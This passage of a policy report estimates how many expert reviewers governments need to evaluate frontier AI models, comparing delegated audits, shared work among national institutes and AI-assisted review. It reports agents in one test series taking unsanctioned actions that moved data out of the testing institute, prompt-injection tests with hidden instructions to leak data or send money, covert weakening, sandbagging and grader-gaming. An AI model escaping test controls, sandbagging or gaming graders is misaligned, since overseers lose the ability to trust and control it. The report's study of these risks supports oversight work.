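- **Accounting-style board:** the board inspects one review in five, using a quarter of the original hours, and spends 300 hours a year on each auditor's general procedures.
- **Clearinghouse:** it inspects as much as the board does and spends another 20 hours per review on checking for conflicts of interest, assigning the auditor and arranging payment.

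| Scheme | Overseer's hours per review | Reviews per overseer per year | External expert hours per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government does the review | 2,840 | 0.6 | 2,840 |
| Company units | 820 | 2.1 | 820 |
| Verification organisations | 310 | 5.5 | 3,150 |
| Accounting-style board | 180 | 9.4 | 3,020 |
| Clearinghouse | 200 | 8.5 | 3,040 |

One government reviewer could therefore oversee between two and nine reviews a year, instead of completing about half of one. The number depends heavily on how much of the work the government checks. If the government checked a quarter of each verification organisation's work instead of a tenth, one person could oversee only 2.3 reviews a year.

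Private auditors would not solve the shortage, as the last column shows. They would still have to do the 2,840 hours of work for each review, and somebody else would have to check it. With verification organisations, the 78 reviews would need about 145 full-time people, compared with 130 if nobody checked the reviewers. That would use up the whole estimated pool, including academics and foreign government staff who could not take most of these jobs.

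The overseers must also be experts. Someone who has never brought out a model's full hacking ability will find it hard to tell whether an auditor has done so. The verification scheme would need about 14 overseers. If they all came from private evaluators, those evaluators would lose more than a fifth of their estimated 63 full-time reviewers. The Commerce Department's centre could instead use its own 12 or so reviewers, but then it would have nobody left to test models. Over time, its staff might lose the practice they need to judge other people's tests. The international team suspected a similar problem among the FAA's engineers.

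A government could stretch its overseers further by adopting the ratio of one FAA employee to 33 Boeing unit members. Four people could then supervise the 130 auditors, and each of the four would be responsible for about 20 reviews a year. This apparently large gain in capacity would leave an overseer about 85 hours for each review, which is less than the time Trajectory Labs spent attacking one model's cyber safeguards plus a little time to read the results.

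Of these schemes, only company units would greatly reduce the demand for external experts. To review each of the 39 models once, governments would need about 19 full-time reviewers, and the five developers would need a total of about 52 staff in their units. The developers could probably provide those people. But most of the findings would come from employees whose pay and careers depend on the company under review, and who would have fewer protections than Boeing's unit members now have.

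Limited delegation could still help if licensed outsiders ran routine checks where an agreed test exists, while government reviewers concentrated on new abilities and the safety case. A trial like the FAA's with Boeing could show whether this is safe. Because models differ more than aircraft of the same type, government and outside reviewers should test the same models instead of taking turns. A government that repeated 20 narrow checks a year, at 260 hours each, would need about three full-time reviewers. Large differences between the results would show which auditors or tests needed attention.

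Compulsory audits could also make the pool grow faster by giving evaluation organizations regular work, which would let them offer permanent jobs and better pay. At $350,000 per person, the 130 auditors would cost about $46 million a year, or roughly $9 million for each of the five developers, which they could easily afford. In the first years, though, the experienced people who trained new recruits would also be busy auditing and supervising other auditors.

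## Sharing review work among national institutes

Governments can also get more reviews from their existing staff by not repeating each other's work. In the loosest form of sharing, institutes agree on common test methods but each does its own testing. In a joint test, several institutes examine the same model and combine their results. Institutes can divide the work by risk, so that one tests models' hacking ability for everybody while another tests their ability in biology. Under mutual recognition, an authority accepts another's results instead of repeating the tests.

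National institutes share some methods, which are new and voluntary, and have run a few joint tests. They divided the work in those tests mostly by language, but no public arrangement makes one country responsible for all the work on a particular risk. There also seems to be no mutual recognition agreement for frontier models. Governments without access to a model have to rely on those that have it, as most did when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

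### The international network

The main forum for this cooperation began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. NAAIMES (2026), the network's guide to best practice, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

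The network has published three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Models | What they tested | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | school mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | safeguards in ten languages, hacking | mainly Singapore and the UK |
| July 2025 | several unnamed models | data leaks and fraud in nine languages, hacking | Singapore for leaks and fraud; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |

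The second exercise produced 6,000 newly translated prompts, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Singapore ran the safeguard tests in all ten languages, and members who had speakers of each language checked the answers. Human reviewers found mistakes in the automated grading, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Baek and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results and lists 46 authors, which shows how many people even a modest joint test can involve.

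The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were harmless requests, but the agent would come across a hidden instruction to leak data or send money to a stranger. The larger of the two models behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller one in about 23%. These rates come from a single run per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

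Canada's reviewers found that both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but apparently only because they were worse at carrying them out. The reviewers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. Scores alone would not have shown the reason for the difference, and an institute without Farsi speakers would probably have missed it.

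In the hacking exercise, Britain, the EU and Australia tested two models with public weights on 119 tasks from two existing benchmarks, normally with ten attempts at each task. They varied the settings, and members including Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse the results. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the AI Office ran some of these tests itself.

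The American institute's role seems to have shrunk. It helped run the first exercise and contributed analysis to the second, but UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list the United States among the participants in the third. The United States did attend the network's meeting that month, according to the Australian Government, and the hacking tests used software the American centre had built.

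The exercises were meant to improve testing methods, and none was a review of a new frontier model before its release. So far, the network has done more to improve reviewers' skills than to reduce the amount of review work.

Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, when they completed their first best practice guide. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guide is for third-party evaluators and covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, elicitation, and keeping logs. Further guidance will focus particularly on agents.

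### Why the same test gave different results

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics test, with eight worked examples in the prompt. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore measured a score of 89.9% and the American institute 96.4%. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the difference to how the software extracted the answer from the model's text and to the limit on how much the model could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

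The gap was larger on the reading test, though no team made a mistake. The British team gave the model basic instructions and scored it at 73.3. Singapore's team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team spent more time on the prompt, told the model to reason step by step, and got 82.7. If a government had set a danger threshold at 80, only the American team would have found that the model crossed it.

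Test settings can also change the results. In the July 2025 hacking tests, one model's average score on the easier benchmark fell by about 39% as the testers increased the randomness of its answers. The other model was less sensitive, probably because its default settings already limited unusual answers. Two institutes using different defaults could therefore disagree about which model was better at hacking.

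Human judgement also varied. Seah and colleagues' annotators disagreed about whether an agent could safely send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some marked unclear cases as a pass or fail, while others more readily marked them as impossible to assess.

Agreeing on methods beforehand helps. The three institutes in the first exercise met weekly to coordinate. For the hacking part of the second exercise, members agreed on the prompts at the start and used the same British software, Inspect, which saved time afterwards.

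But common methods can also spread an outdated assumption. In July 2025, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million per attempt produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and by April 2026 AISI had found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. If the network had made 5 million tokens its standard, every member that followed it would have underestimated Mythos Preview.

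### Agreements between pairs of countries

Britain and the United States have the closest arrangement. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes an agreement to test models jointly, share findings and access to models, and exchange staff. The two institutes ran joint tests in 2024, and in July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

CAISI (2026) published the joint findings on July 23, a week after Kimi K3's release and shortly before Moonshot planned to make the model's weights public. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the hacking test ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the open-weight model with the strongest hacking ability. Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. In AISI's simulated company network,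 Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The assessment shows that two governments can publish a joint result quickly. However, it covered only hacking, and the institutes ran just some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They did not say how they divided the work, so it is unclear whether cooperation saved time. The case was also unusually easy because the model was already public, so neither institute needed early access from an American developer. The assessment came out after the administration halted such reports in June, which suggests that Chinese models are an exception.

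Britain's newer agreements are looser. In the *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, the two countries promise to share evaluation practices, align research priorities and exchange expertise. They also recognise the EU AI Office's powers, so Germany could not accept British test results on that office's behalf.

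The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* announced a memorandum on May 25, 2026, under which the two countries' institutes will share information and may exchange staff. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) also lists joint research, but notes that Australia was still setting up its institute. Britain will therefore probably give more help than it receives in the short term.

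Other members have similar links. The Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* dates from March 2026. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports a joint test with South Korea of whether agents leak data during office and customer-service tasks.

### How much time sharing can save

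Suppose three institutes each spend *H* hours reviewing a model, and 60% of the work is the same for all of them. The rest differs because each government has its own languages, laws and questions. Working separately, they spend 3*H* hours. If they do the common part only once, they spend

0.6*H* + 3 × 0.4*H* = 1.8*H* hours.

The same people can then complete two thirds more reviews (3/1.8 ≈ 1.67). If coordination adds 5% of *H* to each institute's work, the gain falls to 54%.

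For *n* institutes and a common share *c*, output rises by a factor of

*n*/(*c* + *n* × (1 − *c*)).

With ten institutes and the same 60%, the factor is about 2.2. It cannot exceed 2.5, however many countries join, because each still has to do the remaining 40% itself.

This gain comes only once. Sharing adds no experts, and once institutes have stopped duplicating their common work, there is no more duplication to remove. If the number of releases doubled every year, the added work would offset a gain of two thirds in about nine months. At the pool's estimated growth of 19% a year, hiring would take almost three years to produce the same increase.

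The example also assumes that the institutes are the same size, but on the central estimates AISI has 40 full-time reviewers, while CAISSI and the EU AI Office have 12 each. Alone, AISI could complete about 24 standard reviews a year, and each of the others about seven. If AISI did the common 60% of each review for all three, the other two could each cover about 18 models, but AISI would still complete only about 24.

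AISI would therefore want something other than labour in return, most obviously access to models, which the EU AI Office can demand and American agencies may be better placed to obtain. It is unclear, though, whether the AI Office would appoint another government's institute as one of its independent experts.

Dividing review work by risk could also help. Biologists from several countries could together run a full set of biology tests, which a lone biologist in a small institute cannot do.

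### What came before mutual recognition in other fields

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, began its work on chemicals in 1971. Ten years later, its members agreed to accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories followed OECD test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice. A company could then test a pesticide once instead of repeating animal studies for each country.

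The rules on laboratory practice were partly a response to fraud. In the 1970s, American inspectors discovered that a large testing company, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, had fabricated results. Written test methods could not prevent fabrication, so governments also needed to inspect the laboratories. The OECD set common requirements for national inspection in 1989, and from 1997 it let non-members join the system if they met its conditions.

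The agreement covers only data, so two countries can accept the same study and still disagree about whether to allow the chemical. AI institutes could do the same. A government could accept AISI's results on a model's hacking ability and apply its own threshold for danger.

Aviation regulators also came to share review work gradually. The United States had recognised some of the work of individual European authorities for decades before the European Union created a common aviation safety agency in 2002. The two sides signed an aviation safety agreement in 2008, which took effect in 2011. Each authority accepts much of the other's certification work but can examine new or safety-critical features itself.

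The European agency had relied heavily on the FAA's original certification of the 737 MAX, but after the crashes it used that reserved right to conduct its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. It gave approval in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA.

In both fields, recognition came about a decade after the common programme or agency began, and it relied on detailed rules and on checks of the people who applied them. AI institutes could move faster because they can share software and logs immediately. But they have only had a common guide since July 2026, and nobody yet inspects an institute's testing on behalf of the others.

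### What stands in the way

Governments can't easily accept test results if they aren't allowed to see the details behind them. The NSA's hacking test is classified, so an ally might learn that a model crossed the threshold without learning what the threshold was. In a post that UK AISI summarised for the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute favoured as much transparency as possible but would still withhold sensitive weapons and hacking datasets and some information about jailbreaks. That is sensible, but partners would have to take some of the most important results on trust.

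Institutes also test for different purposes. France's institute, in another post from the same meeting, advises evaluators with limited resources to start from the decision their work will inform. The EU AI Office may need evidence that can support a legal order, while AISI mostly advises its government, and CAISI's duties include tracking competition with China. A quick test that satisfies one may be useless to another, so they can share less of the work.

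Developers also have to agree. A company may let an institute test an unreleased model only if the institute does not pass on the details. The UK-US agreement promised shared access to models, but it did not get AISI early access to Mythos 5.1. Companies might still welcome some pooling, because answering questions from one team takes less staff time than answering questions from ten.

Rivalry between governments limits how widely they can pool review work. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that China's president promised in July to cooperate with countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new international AI organisation. If that organisation develops its own tests, the world could end up with two sets of results, with neither side accepting the other's.

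The United States and the EU disagree too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that Virkkunen would keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. She also called for national AI safety organisations to cooperate more closely. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU backs the proposal, and 20 other countries have signed it.

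### How a shared error can go unnoticed

Singapore found its mistake in the mathematics test because two other institutes had run the same test and got higher scores. Under mutual recognition, the others might have accepted Singapore's score of 89.9%, and nobody would have looked for a fault. Pooling removes some of the duplication that lets institutes find errors.

Repeating a test at several institutes does not help if they all repeat the same fault. In the July 2025 exercise, the instructions for one hacking task referred to the file "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt". Seah and colleagues found that this error directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Any institute that used the same task would have given its agent the same wrong filename, and similar scores from several institutes would have seemed to confirm the result.

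The report by Seah and colleagues, which names 70 contributors, contradicts itself. Its detailed analysis shows that Model E got worse when the testers made its answers more random, while Model F was much less affected. Its list of key findings swaps the two models, and so does UK AISI's public summary. A government that read only the summary would have chosen the wrong settings for both models.

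If three institutes each had a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that all three would miss it would be 0.1%. If one institute tested on behalf of all three, the chance of missing it would be 10%. In practice, institutes use many of the same benchmarks and hire people with similar training, so their mistakes are not fully independent and the difference is smaller.

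Institutes could keep some of this protection with a modest amount of extra work. If a second institute repeated a fifth of the common work in the earlier example, the total would rise from 1.8*H* to 1.92*H*, and the gain in output would fall from 67% to 56%. The second institute should write its own prompts and scoring software, because rerunning the first one's code would reproduce its mistakes.

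## Using AI to do part of the review

With present methods, AI could probably let each reviewer complete almost twice as many reviews. Today's pool of reviewers could then just about keep up if releases came at twice the past year's pace, but it would still be far too small if new generations came out weekly. Unlike the one-time gain from sharing work among institutes, this gain could keep growing as AI takes over more tasks.

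### How the human share limits the gain

Suppose that people have to do a share *s* of the work on each review, and that AI does the rest without taking up any of their time. Output per reviewer then rises by a factor of at most

1/*s*.

If *s* is 20%, output can rise by at most a factor of five, however good the AI becomes at the other 80%. If AI only made that 80% ten times faster, output would rise by a factor of about 3.6. If *s* is 50%, the maximum is a factor of two. Real gains are smaller because people have to set up the AI tools and check their results.

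The formula also gives the largest share of each review that people could do at a given pace of development. The pool has about 145 full-time reviewers. A new generation every month would require the work of 200, so people could do up to 72% of each review. A new generation every week would require the work of 870, so people could do no more than about 17%.

### What AI already does

Software already runs most tests. Inspect, which AISI released in April 2024, gives a model tasks and tools, records what it does and scores the result. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the software only has to check whether the model found the right piece of data. Inspect can use a second model to grade open-ended answers.

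The largest measured savings come from running fewer tests. In trials on public benchmarks, AISI's early-stopping tool, optstop, removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper on the method, says a typical trial had 200 tasks with ten attempts each, so cuts of that size would leave 60 to 860 of the 2,000 runs.

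The tool would probably remove a smaller share of runs from a hacking test with only ten attempts, although each of those runs costs much more. It also requires extra data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a single success may be what reviewers are looking for.

Reviewers can also test models with fewer questions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score, which cut the cost of evaluation by 97% to 99%.

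These figures measure runs and computing costs, not reviewer-hours. Running the tests takes only about 240 of the 2,840 hours in a standard review, so even if AI did all of that work, output per reviewer would rise by just 9%.

Using AI to sort transcripts could save more labour. AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from its tests, many of them dozens of pages long. At half an hour each, reading them all would take about 3,200 hours, more than a standard review takes in total. Inspect Scout, which AISI built with the software developer Meridian Labs, searches transcripts for refusals, faulty test set-ups and signs that a model recognised a test. NIST describes a similar tool at CAISI, in which several models each score a transcript and list the relevant messages, so a person can go straight to the evidence.

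*Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026), by the research organisation Transluce, gives an example of how quickly such a tool can work. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex had done worse than the older GPT-5 Codex on a test of computer terminal work. In less than an hour, Transluce's own tool found that the newer model probably did worse because it ran out of time more often. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored seven percentage points higher. Transluce did not measure how long a person would have taken without the tool.

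AISI's Transect tool helps reviewers follow a single very long run. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested it on an AI agent that had to carry out a machine learning project and write a paper. The agent and its helpers generated almost 13 million tokens. The tool used a model to label each of the lead agent's 580 outputs by activity, then put the labels on a timeline with links to the transcript. The model labelled only two outputs as forming hypotheses, and most of the tokens were used for writing and reviewing the paper.

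A reviewer could hardly have seen this pattern by reading samples. But Pilditch and colleagues do not report how much time Transect saves, and they warn that the model may have missed some hypotheses because it gave each output only one main label.

Automated tests also need supervision. The hacking test in which Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise was part of a series of 122 runs with several models, and agents took unsanctioned action in ten of the runs. AISI's security team discovered this after noticing unusual data transfers out of the institute's systems. AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its testing about two months later, after adding real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

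### How much work is left for people

The table estimates how much of a standard review people would still have to do if they used AI wherever it now seems reliable enough. The shares are assumptions.

| Part of the review | Total hours | Share left to people | Hours left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up access | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| Building and adapting tests | 960 | 50% | 480 |
| Elicitation | 320 | 50% | 160 |
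| Running the tests | 240 | 25% | 60 |
| Reading transcripts | 320 | 25% | 80 |
| Checking for cheating and test awareness | 160 | 50% | 80 |
| Studies with people | 160 | 100% | 160 |
| Reading the company's evidence | 360 | 75% | 270 |
| Writing and disclosure | 240 | 50% | 120 |
| Total | 2,840 | 52% | 1,490 |

With 52% of the work left to people, each reviewer can do at most 1.9 times as much. The pool of 145 could then do the work of about 276 reviewers, slightly more than the 260 needed if releases came twice as fast. The gain may be smaller, because the 2,840-hour figure already accounts for some use of these tools.

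Building tests matters most. AI agents can write much of the code, but a person has to decide what a dangerous ability would look like and whether the tasks measure it. If people did 20% of the work of building tests instead of 50%, the ceiling would rise from 1.9 to 2.4.

A fivefold gain would require much bigger changes. People could spend only 568 hours on each review, and 510 of those would go to setting up access, running studies with people and reading the company's evidence, leaving 58 hours for everything else.

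Developers also use AI to work faster. If releases became twice as frequent, in line with METR's estimate for Anthropic, reviewers would need nearly all of their own gain from AI just to keep up.

### Whether AI can judge the evidence

Humans would need to do a much smaller share of the review if AI could judge whether a company's evidence supports its claims. There seems to be no good direct test of this, but a related test gives reason for caution. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Ten safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one much higher than the other.

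The best model, Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error with 92 pairs is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Newer models are therefore not necessarily better at this kind of judgement.

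The experts' choices are an imperfect standard, because the experts agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions. A model that disagrees with them may sometimes be right. But Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, which is a fault whether or not the experts are right. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

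A second study from August 2026 seems to show the opposite. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked the scores and tried again. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop their own methods.

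The agents' best methods beat the researchers' methods. For deception, they closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the researchers' methods closed 20%, according to Anthropic. The agents' methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start did not improve the results.

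The two studies are compatible because only the second gave the AI a score. In TASTE, the model had to judge a proposal before anyone had run the experiment, so it could not learn from a result. In the second study, an agent with a poor idea learned within the hour that the idea had failed, and could try another. This kind of trial and error is also cheap, since agents in an earlier Anthropic study of a different measurable problem cost about $22 an hour, roughly a tenth of the hourly cost of a reviewer at $350,000 a year.

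Research in other fields shows a similar split. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well models design experiments for problems with a measurable result, Claude Opus 5.5 beat a baseline made up of the best human attempt at each task. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

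Only some review tasks have measurable results. AI can try thousands of ways to get past a safeguard, because each attempt can be scored by whether it produces the forbidden answer. A person judging whether Anthropic's evidence rules out hidden sabotage has no such score. frmsaul (2026) makes a similar distinction for safety research in the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, and argues that automating the measurable tasks would free people to decide what to measure. For reviewers, that would mean spending less time on test runs and more on the safety case.

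Handing the safety case over to AI too would be risky. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing alignment research could produce disastrously misleading safety cases even without trying to sabotage the work. If reviewers used similar AI to check those safety cases, that AI could easily miss the same mistakes.

### When a reviewer's AI is not independent

The companies under review also make many of the best AI tools. In the Transect example, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the work of an agent that ran on the same model. It labelled each output five times, and all five labels matched for 82% of outputs. Pilditch and colleagues stress that such agreement shows consistency, not correctness. If a model doesn't treat a shortcut as cheating when it does a task, a copy of it may not flag the shortcut either, and repeating the labelling won't help.

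A model can also learn to produce output that AI graders rate highly. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at this. This is his impression, not a measurement, but it suggests that reviewers should be careful with high scores that come only from AI graders.

Developers also control the tools reviewers use. A reviewer who relied on Fable 5 in June 2026 could have received covertly weakened analysis, then lost the tool mid-review when the government suspended it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' statistical method can help with covert weakening, because it can detect when a company has changed the model behind an interface.

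### What it costs to check the tools

Reviewers can have models from different companies label each transcript, then read the passages the models disagree on. If the models disagree on 15% of 1,000 transcripts and each disagreement takes five minutes to settle, this takes about 13 hours. But a developer may refuse to let a rival's model read transcripts from its unreleased model. Reviewers could run open-weight models on their own computers instead, though AISI found that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Models from different companies may also share faults, since they learn from much of the same text.

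**Planted errors.** Reviewers can insert known examples of cheating into transcripts and count how many the AI finds. AISI used a similar exercise to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging. If people spend an hour on each of 60 examples and reuse the set for four models, the work averages 15 hours per review. An AI that found 54 of the 60 would have a detection rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 95%. That rate would apply only to the kinds of cheating included in the set.

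People can spot-check the AI's review by reading a random sample of the transcripts it passed as clean. If they read 100 and find no problems, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the rest have one. At 20 minutes per transcript, this takes 33 hours. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 transcripts and 100 hours. The longest hacking runs would need a different approach, because a single transcript can take a person 250 hours to read.

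Together, the quicker versions of these checks would take about 60 hours per review and lower the maximum gain from 1.9 to 1.8. They are worth the time because without them a reviewer would not know how far to trust the AI's labels.

AI judgements about a safety case are harder to check. Reviewers can put a wrong figure into the document and see whether the AI finds it, but they have no known correct answer for whether the whole argument holds. They would have to compare the AI's judgement with those of several experts, which takes a lot of expert time. The ratings and discussions for TASTE took about 90 researcher-hours and produced only 92 usable pairs.
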